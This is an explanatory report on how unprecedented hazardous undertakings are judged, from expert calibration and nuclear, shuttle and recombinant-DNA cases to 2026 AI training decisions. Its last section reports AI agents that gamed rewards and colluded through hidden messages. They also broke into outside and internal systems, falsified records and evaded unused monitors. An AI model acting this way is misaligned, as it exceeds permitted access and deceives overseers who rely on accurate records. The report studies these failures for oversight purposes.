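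More reviews of the same kind may add little. In 2007 one of the LHC's magnet units burst during a test because its designers had overlooked "some very simple balance of forces", in the words of the director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that built it. Four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 had also missed the flaw. If each review had an independent one-in-ten chance of missing it, the chance of all four doing so would be one in 10,000. It is more likely that the reviewers all checked the same things.

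## How accurate is expert judgment without a record to learn from?

Four reviews missed the fault in the LHC's magnets, even though engineers had been building accelerator magnets for decades. Experts making a first-of-a-kind hazard decision have much less experience to draw on. Researchers in many fields have scored expert judgments against answers that became known later, and their results give some idea of how much the lack of experience matters.

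### When to trust intuition

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started with opposite views of expert intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders who could tell when a house was likely to collapse, and others in his field had studied nurses who recognised dangerous infections in newborns before blood tests came back. Kahneman had interviewed officer candidates in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about each new candidate.

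Kahneman and Klein compared their evidence and found that they mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses meet both conditions. Stock pickers don't meet the first, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Long-range political forecasters don't meet it either, and those the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

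A first-of-a-kind hazard decision fails the second condition because nobody has seen the outcome of a similar decision, though it may partly meet the first. Uranium nuclei obeyed the same laws before and after the first reactor started, and Fermi's group made up for some of the missing practice by predicting each reading before taking it. The biologists at Asilomar had no such feedback and did not know which regularities in ordinary bacteria would also hold in altered ones.

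They did have skill at related work, but such skill can mislead. Kahneman and Klein call most expertise "fractionated", meaning that people are good at some parts of their job and poor at others. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail, and auditors who are reliable on unpaid invoices may be much worse at spotting fraud. Neither the expert nor an observer can easily tell where the skill stops. Confidence is a poor guide, because people tend to feel confident when their information fits together, even if it is weak or redundant.

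These conditions concern intuition, and a physicist with a calculation relies on more than that. But someone still has to judge which effects belong in the calculation. A statistical formula can't make that judgment, because building one requires a body of similar cases. Where formulas have been available, they have usually done at least as well as people. In 136 studies that compared the two, mostly in psychology and medicine, formulas did better in 63, about as well in 65 and worse in 8.

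### Scoring the experts

In the 1970s the engineers Mary Ellen Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known soil specialists to predict how high an embankment could go before its clay foundation failed. Each specialist also gave a range they judged to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it.

If the ranges had been sound and the errors independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been less than 1%. But the specialists were all judging the same embankment, so one unusual property of its clay could have misled them all. The result is therefore weaker evidence than seven separate failures would be. It still fits a wider pattern, as *Geotechnical Engineering Reliability* finds that experts on soil generally estimate average trends well but understate their uncertainty. The *2021 Terzaghi Lecture* (2023), a review of risk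 analysis for dams and similar works, classes most of this uncertainty as epistemic, because the ground's properties are already fixed and engineers don't know enough about them.

Physicists provide a longer record, because they publish an error with each measurement. In 1986, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared the stated errors of physical constants with later values. The stated errors shrank over the years, but the recommended values often jumped outside the ranges that earlier reviewers had given. In 1941, for example, the physicist Raymond Birge put the speed of light at 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. Today's accepted value is about 16 higher, four times his stated error. Several measurements from those years agreed with each other but were all too low. One suspected reason is a bandwagon effect, in which people look harder for mistakes when their result differs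 from everyone else's. That would make the agreement weaker evidence that the measurements were right.

Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, made a similar check on 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, from medicine to particle physics. If errors followed the usual bell curve, two measurements would disagree by more than five times their combined uncertainty about once in 1.7 million comparisons. Bailey found such disagreements up to 100,000 times as often, or about one comparison in 17. These scientists had good instruments and colleagues eager to correct them. They could allow for the errors they had thought of, but the rest were much harder to estimate.

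More recently, Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, scored more than 60,000 judgments by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials had strong incentives to be accurate, but they were overwhelmingly overconfident, much like the general public. They were also especially prone to false positives, judging things true that were not. In a safety decision, this tendency might raise or lower experts' estimates of the danger, depending on whether they are asked if the activity is dangerous or if it is safe. Friedman thinks these flaws can be addressed, but his results do not show how the same officials would judge a hazard with no precedent.

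### Cooke's method

If experts vary in how well they judge their own uncertainty, it seems sensible to test them first and listen more to those who do well. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method, often called the Classical Model. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) sets out the steps.

Suppose the owner of a new dam asks a group of experts how far it will settle. The organisers write perhaps ten test questions from the same field. They know the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not. For each question, every expert gives three numbers. The true value should have a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. The three numbers divide the possible values into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.

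The organisers then count how many answers fell in each band and work out

$$2M\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

where $M$ is the number of test questions, $p_i$ is the share of answers that band $i$ should catch and $s_i$ is the share that it did catch. The result is zero if the two match exactly, and it grows as they diverge. A standard statistical table (for the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom) converts it into the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. That probability is the expert's calibration score.

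An expert could avoid a bad score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so a second score, for information, rewards narrow ones. The organisers multiply the two scores and weight the experts in proportion. Here is an invented example with two experts and ten test questions:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in each band, lowest to highest | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 2, 3, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.014 |
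| Information score | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Product | 0.415 | 0.021 |
| Weight | 95% | 5% |

Expert B gave narrower ranges, but half the answers fell outside them, when only about one in ten should have. Suppose A puts the chance that the dam will settle by more than half a metre at 30%, and B puts it at 2%. A plain average gives 16%, while the weighted average gives about 29%. In practice, organisers usually set a minimum calibration score and ignore anyone below it, which could leave A's 30% as the answer.

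Organisers have to average the experts' probabilities, not the ends of their ranges. If one expert's range is 5 to 25 and another's is 40 to 60, averaging the ends gives 22.5 to 42.5. Most of that range lies between 25 and 40, where both experts think the true value is very unlikely to be. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that averaging the ends produced ranges that failed the usual statistical test of calibration in 18 of 33 studies.

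The method has produced a large set of expert judgments on questions with known answers. Cooke and Goossens reviewed 45 panels in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, nearly all of which worked under contract for a decision-maker. Hanea and Nane plotted the calibration scores of 322 experts from the studies done before 2006, and 73% scored below 0.05. If all the experts had been well calibrated, only about 5% would have scored that low.

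### Weighting or a plain average?

Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies done between 2006 and 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts. In all but one study, weighting the experts' judgments beat a plain average on the questions used to set the weights. This test favors weighting because it uses the same questions to set the weights and to test them. A fairer test sets the weights using some questions and then predicts the answers to the others.

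Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, tested weighting by removing one question at a time. Weighting did better in 9 of the 14 studies he examined, which could easily have been luck. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for weighting across 28 studies, but not when they extended the analysis to 40.

Cooke replied that removing one question at a time biases the test against weighting experts by their record. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads, another gives it 20%, and it lands heads and tails equally often. The two deserve equal weight, so their combined forecast is 50%. If you remove one tail from the record, the first expert looks four times as credible as the second. That lowers the combined chance of tails to 32%, even though the toss to be predicted is the tail that was removed.

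Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights using 80% of the questions in each study, predicted the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. Weighting beat the plain average in 26 of the 33 studies. If the methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would happen about once in a thousand tries. Cooke was testing his own method, but he and Colson also published results that count against it. On unseen questions, the weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the plain average, but their calibration score was only about three quarters as high. Weighting still scored higher overall because the scoring multiplies informativeness by calibration.

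Colson and Cooke consider the loss of calibration small, since individual experts' scores often differ by factors of thousands. For many purposes, a narrower range justifies that loss. A builder ordering concrete, for example, may prefer a narrow range that is occasionally wrong. But in a first-of-a-kind hazard decision, the main worry is that the truth lies outside the range, and the plain average was slightly better at avoiding that.

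Formal methods can also make people more confident than they should be. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander point out that using experts, consulting several of them and following an elicitation procedure all increase people's trust in a safety analysis, and they ask whether that trust is justified. For Cooke's method it is partly justified, at least on questions like the test questions.

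### Castle Bravo

Weighting experts' judgments differently cannot correct for something they have all left out. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it was 15 because a fuel ingredient they had treated as inert reacted. Fallout reached inhabited islands, and the Americans took about two days to evacuate the people of Rongelap. It also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of the crew died that September.

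Better measurements of the reactions in the model would not have fixed the prediction. The physicists who studied atmospheric ignition had assumed the worst about their unmeasured reaction, but the Bravo designers left theirs out of the model, which in effect gave it a strength of zero. That may have been a reasonable best guess, but it left no protection if it was wrong.

Klein devised the premortem, an exercise that might catch some omissions of this kind. A team imagines that its plan has already ended in disaster, and everyone takes two minutes to write down why. Then each person reads out reasons, starting with the leader. Kahneman and Klein recommend it because people think of more criticisms when told that failure is certain, and because doubters tend to fall silent as an organisation commits to a plan. More criticisms don't guarantee the right one, and someone at a premortem in 1954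 would still have had to doubt that the ingredient was inert.

### The Space Shuttle

Before the shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, NASA's managers officially predicted one failure in 100,000 launches (Perlmutter, 2024). Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle and its crew at about one in 100, a thousand times higher.

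The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss, which did little to settle whether the engineers or the managers were right about the risk. The chance of such a record was about 79% if the engineers were right and nearly 100% if the managers were, so it barely favoured the managers' estimate. To show from flights alone that the risk was no worse than one in 100,000, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss.

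When the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights. Using the engineers' estimate of a one in 100 risk per flight, the chance of losing at least two is about 39%. Using the managers' estimate, it is about one in a million. Even the engineers may have been optimistic, since a NASA study reported in 2011 put the risk on the early flights at around one in ten.

Feedback probably explains part of the difference. Engineers inspected the parts that came back worn or damaged, while managers mostly saw that the shuttle came back. Managers also had a launch schedule to defend. At the gain-of-function symposium summarised by the National Academies, Gavin Huntley-Fenner warned that people take the rarity of accidents as a sign that things are going well, when they may be watching the wrong indicators. The engineers had better indicators, and their estimate was much closer to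 the truth. This is one of the more hopeful findings for first-of-a-kind decisions, because engineers can learn from worn parts before anything fails completely.

### Beyond the test questions

Cooke's method assumes that experts who do well on the test questions will also do well on the real one. Hanea and Nane want the test questions to be as close as possible to the real one, and admit that nobody yet knows how well experts extrapolate to neighbouring subjects. In their example, a parasite had begun to infect a new species of oyster. There were no data on that combination, so the organisers wrote test questions about the same parasite in another oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster. These substitutes seem sensible, though the new combination might differ from them in a way that matters. Skill may also not carry over between types of question. In a couple of studies, experts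 who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other.

For a first reactor, or a forecast of catastrophe from AI, the closest available test questions differ more from the real question than a question about one oyster differs from a question about another. They also test a different level of probability. Ten questions can show roughly whether an expert's 90% ranges contain the answer 90% of the time. But checking claims of one in a thousand would take thousands of questions, and a claim of one in a million is as impractical to check as Weinberg's figure for reactor accidents.

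A contributor to *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, says that no mathematical fix for overconfidence, such as stretching every range by a standard amount, works consistently even for ordinary ranges. The contributor adds that some psychological techniques might help a lot. Someone facing a very small stated risk therefore has good reason to think the expert is too sure, but no reliable way to calculate by how much.

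The famous cases are also a biased sample. People remember Castle Bravo and *Challenger* because they went badly, and the ignition question because the fear was dramatic and the physicists were right. Five weeks after Bravo, the Koon test in the same series produced about a tenth of its predicted yield. That prediction was further off than Bravo's, but Koon is much less well known because it did much less damage. Historians also have little reason to write about an expert who called something safe when it went ahead and nothing happened. Without those cases, nobody can say how often expert judgment fails in decisions of this kind.

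Calibration studies avoid this problem by counting every answer the experts give, but they can cover only questions whose correct answers eventually become known. When nothing goes wrong after a decision, it often remains unclear how risky the decision was. If an activity carried a one-in-ten risk of disaster, an expert who called it perfectly safe would appear to have been right nine times out of ten.

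## Who was consulted, and who was left out?

If nobody can score an expert's judgment of a new hazard, it matters more who the expert is, who checks the work and what each stands to gain. Here is how six decisions compare.

| Decision | Who analysed the risk | Who checked the analysis | Who decided | Stake in going ahead | Say for those exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reactor, 1942 | Fermi's group | Compton, then Groves and senior project scientists | Compton, with Groves's consent | All were working to get a bomb built | None. The neighbours did not know |
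| Trinity, 1945 | Project physicists | Other project physicists | Oppenheimer, Groves and their staff | The same | None. The Army hid the test |
| Fermi 1, 1956 | The company's designers | The AEC's advisory committee | The AEC's commissioners | The company had money at risk and the AEC wanted nuclear power to succeed. The advisers had less to gain | Unions got a hearing after the permit, then lost in court |
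| Asilomar, 1975 | Three groups, mostly biologists | The other participants | The participants, then NIH | Most participants wanted to use the technique, and NIH funded it | None at the meeting. NIH held a public meeting later |
| Gain-of-function reviews, 2014–17 | Researchers on both sides, then Gryphon | NSABB and National Academies symposia | The White House and HHS | Researchers wanted funding, and the government had paid for such work. Gryphon was a hired outsider | Americans could comment. People abroad had no formal role |
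| Colliders, 1999–2008 | Physicists chosen by the laboratories | Physicists elsewhere who read the published reviews | The laboratories' managers | The laboratories had built the machines, and some reviewers worked there | None, though critics could publish |

In five of the six cases, the main analysis came from people who wanted the work to go ahead. This is hard to avoid because the people who understand a new technique are mostly the people developing it. The people who checked the analysis were a more varied group, but the most independent of them had the least power. The advisers on Fermi 1 and the outside critics of the colliders could only object. When the people at risk got a say, it was only after someone had issued a permit, agreed the rules or finished the first experiments.

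### Facts, stakes and values

Compton did not ask his university's president about the reactor because he thought only specialists could judge the facts. Weinberg partly agreed, writing that a biologist with no training in quantum electrodynamics would not attend a meeting on it and could not follow it anyway. Small experiments in Idaho had raised doubts about the emergency cooling of reactors. More experiments could settle the matter, but Weinberg feared that public hearings would force a decision first. He also complained that an unlikely accident starts to sound plausible once people discuss it in public.

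Others object to letting specialists judge alone when they have a stake in the answer. *Dealing With Experts*, a 1977 article from the left-wing scientists' group Science for the People, listed what a researcher can gain from exploiting a discovery quickly, including publications, jobs and the respect of colleagues. Most people living near the laboratory gain none of these. The prospect of such gains can lead a researcher to believe sincerely that a risk is worth taking, so the argument does not depend on anyone being dishonest.

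Another view is that the public should decide how much risk is acceptable, whoever works out the facts. Weinberg's idea of trans-science supports this. He applied the term to the radiation experiment that would need eight billion mice, to subjects too variable to predict, such as what one political leader will do in a crisis, and to questions of what is worth doing.

Weinberg wanted different institutions to handle different questions, and used the supersonic airliner as an example. Scientists could establish by their usual methods that more sunlight causes more skin cancer. They were less sure whether the aircraft's exhaust would damage the ozone layer, so a formal hearing with opposing experts might help. Whether to build the aircraft was a political question. Weinberg thought that cross-examination would push experts to admit where their knowledge ended. In a bitter dispute over low doses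 of radiation, neither side had been willing to say that the question was unanswerable.

Weinberg directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory and had spent his career on reactors, yet he favoured public involvement. He wrote that the public's right to take part is "as great as the public demands it to be". He partly credited public debate for the extra safety equipment on American reactors, though he acknowledged that an influential advisory committee might explain it instead.

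The three positions conflict mainly over probabilities. If specialists have no way to tell whether a bacterium will escape and spread, their estimate depends partly on their temperament and interests. An outsider then has good reason to ask how they reached it, even though the question is factual and so seems to be one for specialists.

### Asilomar's guest list

Science for the People sent an open letter to the Asilomar conference asking for a "larger community" to share in the decision. Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, later said that most participants "just read and threw away" the letter, and he was concerned that the group was absent. The group stayed away partly by choice. Cobb quotes one member, Jonathan King, as saying it would have been "a set-up" to have one left-winger among 150 people.

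Laboratory technicians, who would probably have been among the first infected, were not represented either. Scheffler recounts that Science for the People's chapter at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed 150 technicians, students and others in 1976 and drew attention to poor training and a lack of clean places to eat. These ordinary problems can undermine containment.

Critics also complain that participants treated risk as a purely technical matter and left ethics and social effects off the agenda, as Yi (2025) summarises in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. The agenda left out money too. Stanford University had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Paul Berg knew about it. Berg was not one of the inventors, and biochemists at Stanford had pressed the university to justify the application, but people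 asked to trust the meeting's judgment would still have wanted to know about it.

David Baltimore ruled out discussion of biological weapons on the first morning, although he called recombinant DNA possibly the most potent technique for making them. The plasmid group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty banning such use. The organisers left this out, and Baltimore explained that participants were split and that some saw it as a question of free inquiry. Shortly afterwards, an official from the US arms control agency telephoned him to say that a 1972 treaty already covered new biological weapons. An arms control specialist at the meeting could have told everyone that. But a statement from Asilomar would hardly have stopped the Soviet Union, which had already started a secret programme to make such weapons with recombinant DNA.

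Participants had a reasonable defence of the narrow agenda. They barely agreed on containment in four days and would probably have agreed on nothing if they had also discussed weapons, patents and the ethics of altering human genes. Many reform-minded scientists of the time also thought that scientists should lead, because weighing the benefits against the risks took expertise (Peterson 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). Berg and Singer later credited the conference with opening an exceptional era for public discussion of science policy (1995, *The recombinant DNA controversy*).

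This defends the agenda better than the choice of participants, since technicians and more specialists in infectious disease would have had plenty to say about containment. Leaving the public out also did not prevent a public argument. Fredrickson describes "half a decade of recriminations and anxiety" after the meeting, with town meetings, draft laws and attempts to stop the research in court.

### The Cambridge board

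Some of that argument took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT. In February 1976 Harvard advertised a public meeting about renovating laboratory space. The notice did not mention recombinant DNA, and few people came. In June a newspaper ran a cover story on "Biohazards at Harvard", and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting the university, called hearings. The city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed the two highest levels of containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It later extended the moratorium by three months.

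The council also asked for a review board, and the city manager, James Sullivan, chose its members. He explained his reasoning in a letter (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a panel of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected the two sides to spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a panel of scientists, because scientists were the ones disagreeing and he doubted he could find any without a fixed view. He chose residents instead, including a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a former mayor and a doctor who specialised in infectious disease. None was a research scientist in the field. The board was not wholly neutral, though, since one member, Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University academic, was aligned with Science for the People.

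The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended letting the research proceed under rules slightly stricter than NIH's, and the city council made nearly all of the board's recommendations law. The city banned experiments needing the highest level of containment and set up its own biohazards committee. The rules also required safety training and put technicians on the universities' biohazard committees, according to the National Library of Medicine.

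The board's members wrote that such decisions should not be left to "the inner circles of the scientific establishment". They thought their independence had helped, because they never worried whether the universities would lose money or staff. But they said the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering were outside their remit, so they kept to much the same agenda as Asilomar.

George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the debate, both praised the board's work. Their praise is good evidence that lay people can learn enough in about 100 hours to earn specialists' respect. It is weaker evidence that lay people can catch a serious mistake, because the board mostly agreed with NIH and the hazard turned out to be small. Cambridge may also have had an unusually good supply of expert witnesses.

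Cambridge's restrictions did hinder some scientists. Baltimore complained that the city barred research he wanted to do, though NIH allowed it. Walter Gilbert of Harvard, fearing delay, took some of his gene-cloning experiments to a British government laboratory at Porton Down. Melvin Chalfen, the city's health commissioner, had little sympathy. He thought that researchers who lacked organisms safe enough for their experiments had a reason to create them.

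Biotechnology companies later saw an advantage in Cambridge's rules. When Biogen sought an American site in 1980, one of its executives preferred Cambridge because "the battle […] has been fought" there, while neighbouring towns were unpredictable. Another company, the Genetics Institute, tried Somerville, which had no rules. About 200 residents came to a meeting, and the city would not issue a permit. The company gave up on the site and eventually settled in Cambridge. The rules were only part of the attraction, because both companies also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT.

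The city reconvened its review board to consider Biogen's plans, and the board found that many buildings near the proposed site had leaky wooden sewer pipes more than 100 years old. Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste before releasing it. In June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink anyway. The company said the bacteria were not dangerous.

### The science court

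In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed what journalists later called a science court. Experts who disagreed would question each other before judges who were also scientists, but from other fields, so that they had no stake in the dispute. The judges would rule only on facts, such as how many cancers a dose of radiation would cause, and others would decide how many were acceptable.

The sociologist Allan Mazur, who had a similar idea and joined the campaign for a science court, tells its history in *The Science Court* (1993). President Ford's administration set up a task force, and by January 1977 the leaders of the main American scientific societies had endorsed a trial run. Jimmy Carter became president within days, his staff had other priorities, and the government never held the trial run.

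Mazur and Kantrowitz ran small versions at universities instead. One concerned whether the electromagnetic fields around high-voltage power lines harm health. Scientists on the two sides had testified at the same hearings in New York but had never discussed their disagreements with each other. Mazur asked the critics of the power lines for a list of factual claims and sent it to their opponents, who called the claims vague and untestable. The critics revised the list, and their opponents thought it was much better. Mazur stopped there, satisfied that the two sides could isolate the facts in dispute. Kantrowitz held hearings on the chemicals that leaked at Love Canal, New York, and on the "Star Wars" missile defence plan.

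In these trials the experts disagreed about fewer facts than anyone had expected. Nobody could resolve the remaining disagreements, usually because the data did not exist. Mazur concluded that the court could replace its judges with a referee who helped both sides write down what they agreed and disagreed on.

That would have been useful in the argument between Lipsitch and Fouchier over laboratory accidents. A referee could have shown early on that they differed mainly over how much credit to give precautions, but could not have settled that question. In every trial, the side that was losing the political fight wanted to take part and the winning side had to be prodded, so a funder or regulator would probably have to insist that both sides participate. The evidence from the trials is also weak because supporters of the idea ran them. The court is now used mainly in teaching. According to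 Gavi's *Could ‘Science Courts’ help build public trust?*, students at the University of Minnesota have argued cases before juries of local volunteers since 2018.

### Analysis and deliberation

Mazur thought it easy in practice to separate facts from policy. The US National Research Council's 1996 model is based on the view that values affect which facts people look for. Officials, specialists and people who might be affected first discuss which harms matter and what they need to know. Analysts then study those questions by accepted scientific methods and report back to the group. Discussing the results may raise new questions for the analysts, and the process repeats until someone has to decide.

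Baruch Fischhoff called for a process like this at the 2014 gain-of-function symposium, because the terms of any analysis favour some interests over others. Monica Schoch-Spana, a public health researcher, gave the symposium the example of people living near a laboratory. They would be the first at risk if a virus escaped, so they need to know whether local hospitals could treat the sick and stop the spread. An estimate of expected deaths worldwide would not tell them. She also cited a 2008 Research Council review, summarised by the National Academies, which found that residents had often used local knowledge to correct analyses that experts had misapplied. A national committee could easily miss a detail such as Cambridge's sewer pipes.

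The gain-of-function reviews came closest to this model, with one symposium before Gryphon's analysis and another after it. But most of the speakers were specialists or officials, and participants raised doubts about relative risk only after Gryphon had done most of its work. The model also has no obvious way to represent everyone a pandemic could reach, or to end the discussion if people still disagree.

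### Secrecy, deadlines and delay

In a secret project, only insiders can check the analysis. Everyone who reviewed the first reactor or the ignition calculation already worked on the bomb programme. The collider reviewers had a stake too, but because they published their reasoning, physicists elsewhere soon found the gap in the argument from the Moon. Secrecy can also weaken dissent. While the AEC kept its advisers' letter on Fermi 1 confidential, the public could not know that the experts had doubts.

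When work will go ahead unless someone objects in time, a deadline favours those who want to proceed, because objectors have to find the flaw and persuade others before it arrives. In the last hours before lunch at Asilomar, participants were still trying to add a ban on the most dangerous experiments. Berg found wording that most accepted, but it left open whether better containment might one day allow those experiments.

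Wide consultation also has drawbacks. Cambridge's six-month moratorium delayed work that turned out to be harmless, and people could die if a new drug or vaccine were delayed for longer. Public debate can also spread dangerous knowledge, a problem the bird flu papers raised. People cannot fully check a claim about what makes a virus spread without learning something about how to make one spread.

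One partial answer is to let a small group see the dangerous details and a larger one decide how much risk to accept. The Cambridge board needed to know how likely bacteria were to escape and what they might do, but it did not need instructions for making them. The third-party body planned for gain-of-function research might serve as the small group. The larger group would still have to accept the probability without checking it, as James Conant did with Bethe's calculation. It would have less reason to trust the figure if the people who checked it also wanted the work to go ahead.

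## Who decides today whether an unprecedented AI training run goes ahead?

The company that wants an AI model also decides whether its training run goes ahead. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, stopped part of its training twice in 2026 after its models reached computer systems it had meant to keep them out of. It published reports on what went wrong and let outside researchers study the worst incident. These decisions are therefore unusually well documented, although most of the documents come from OpenAI.

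### Danger before release

An AI model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, often by writing and running code on the company's computers, and the training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward, which is not always what the developers wanted. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives an old example in which an AI playing a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets and never finished the race. Developers call this reward hacking. It is harmless in a boat game, but a model that is good at finding flaws in software may pursue its reward through systems unrelated to its task.

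Models in development can also be riskier than the versions released to the public. They may not have finished their safety training, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, and developers test them with some safeguards switched off to find the limits of their abilities. After the July incident, OpenAI ran the same kind of test with the software and instructions that surround the public ChatGPT, and found that these could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure more than 100-fold. A released model's good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how the same model behaves in the laboratory.

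Staff also use unreleased models in their own work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, then let some staff use the model again.

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, has the same problem. It reported that a model called Mythos 5 had taken harmful actions to complete a task. According to Fortune (2026), the model initially concluded that it was in a simulation and did not change that conclusion after finding evidence of a live internet connection. Both companies partly blamed their reinforcement learning environments.

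### The July incident

In May and June OpenAI began reinforcement learning on several research models that it did not plan to release. In late May, staff saw an agent (a copy of a model working on a task by itself) reach the internet, which it should not have been able to do. They also saw signs that agents were leaving messages for one another, though each was supposed to work alone. On 4 July heavy activity by the agents knocked out an internal service. The security team opened an investigation the next day, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the service. By 8 July OpenAI had restarted its cybersecurity tests.

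That restart was a go/no-go decision, though it looked like routine repair work. As far as OpenAI's account shows, staff wanted evidence only that the service was sound. The larger fault was in how the models behaved, but the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the agents' messages or what they implied, and assumed they were dealing only with a faulty service.

The agents soon began exchanging messages again. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and over the next week they got further into OpenAI's own research systems. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's security alarm went off. OpenAI connected the intrusion to the alarm on 20 July. Fortune (2026) also traces the first signs to May, citing what OpenAI staff told a security conference.

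OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes three safeguards meant to reinforce each other: monitoring to catch bad behaviour, alignment training to make it less likely, and security to limit what a model can reach. All three failed in July. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning but did not run them on these tests. Training had made matters worse, because attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during one run and then earned rewards. OpenAI had checked the isolation of the test environment, but the environment had flaws that nobody knew about.

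The three failures were connected. OpenAI had judged an internal test to be less risky than a public product, and because of that one judgment it ran the test without the monitoring and the protections that customers' versions have. Only the isolation was left to contain the agents, which were good at finding flaws in software.

The test added to the problem. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those were impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The agents rarely gave up, and some turned to riskier methods as they kept working.

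OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This is encouraging, but the company had used what it learned from its investigation to make the monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. To that extent, it tested them on the incident it had used to improve them, which is the same weakness as scoring experts on the questions used to set their weights.

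### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

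OpenAI named searching for answers as a main cause. METR concluded that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the scoring program worked. The agents' written reasoning shows that they expected the program to reject answers obtained by cheating, though OpenAI had never built such a check. Hiding the answers would therefore not have removed the motive METR identified.

METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated. Safety arguments that rely on monitoring depend on accurate records of what a model did, so even these minor falsifications make such arguments less secure.

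METR's report is good evidence about what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but not about whether OpenAI's planned fixes work, because the investigation did not cover them. It also did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems or the company's handling of the affair. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. The researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable.

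They also admit that they knew a report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator who needs the company's permission to return is in a weaker position than one who can insist on access.

### The August pause and the held run

After discovering the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided, workload by workload, what could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training, other research and work on customer products continued.

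During these weeks OpenAI was also testing Astra, its next major model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. The preliminary test results were strong enough that OpenAI "cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time", according to a statement reproduced by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

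That wording puts the burden on OpenAI to show that a model is safe. Because it could not show this for Astra, it applied its strictest security rules without first showing that the model was dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading laboratory had publicly slowed a model specifically over cyber concerns. OpenAI based the decision on its own tests, and its announcement does not name the people who made the decision. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

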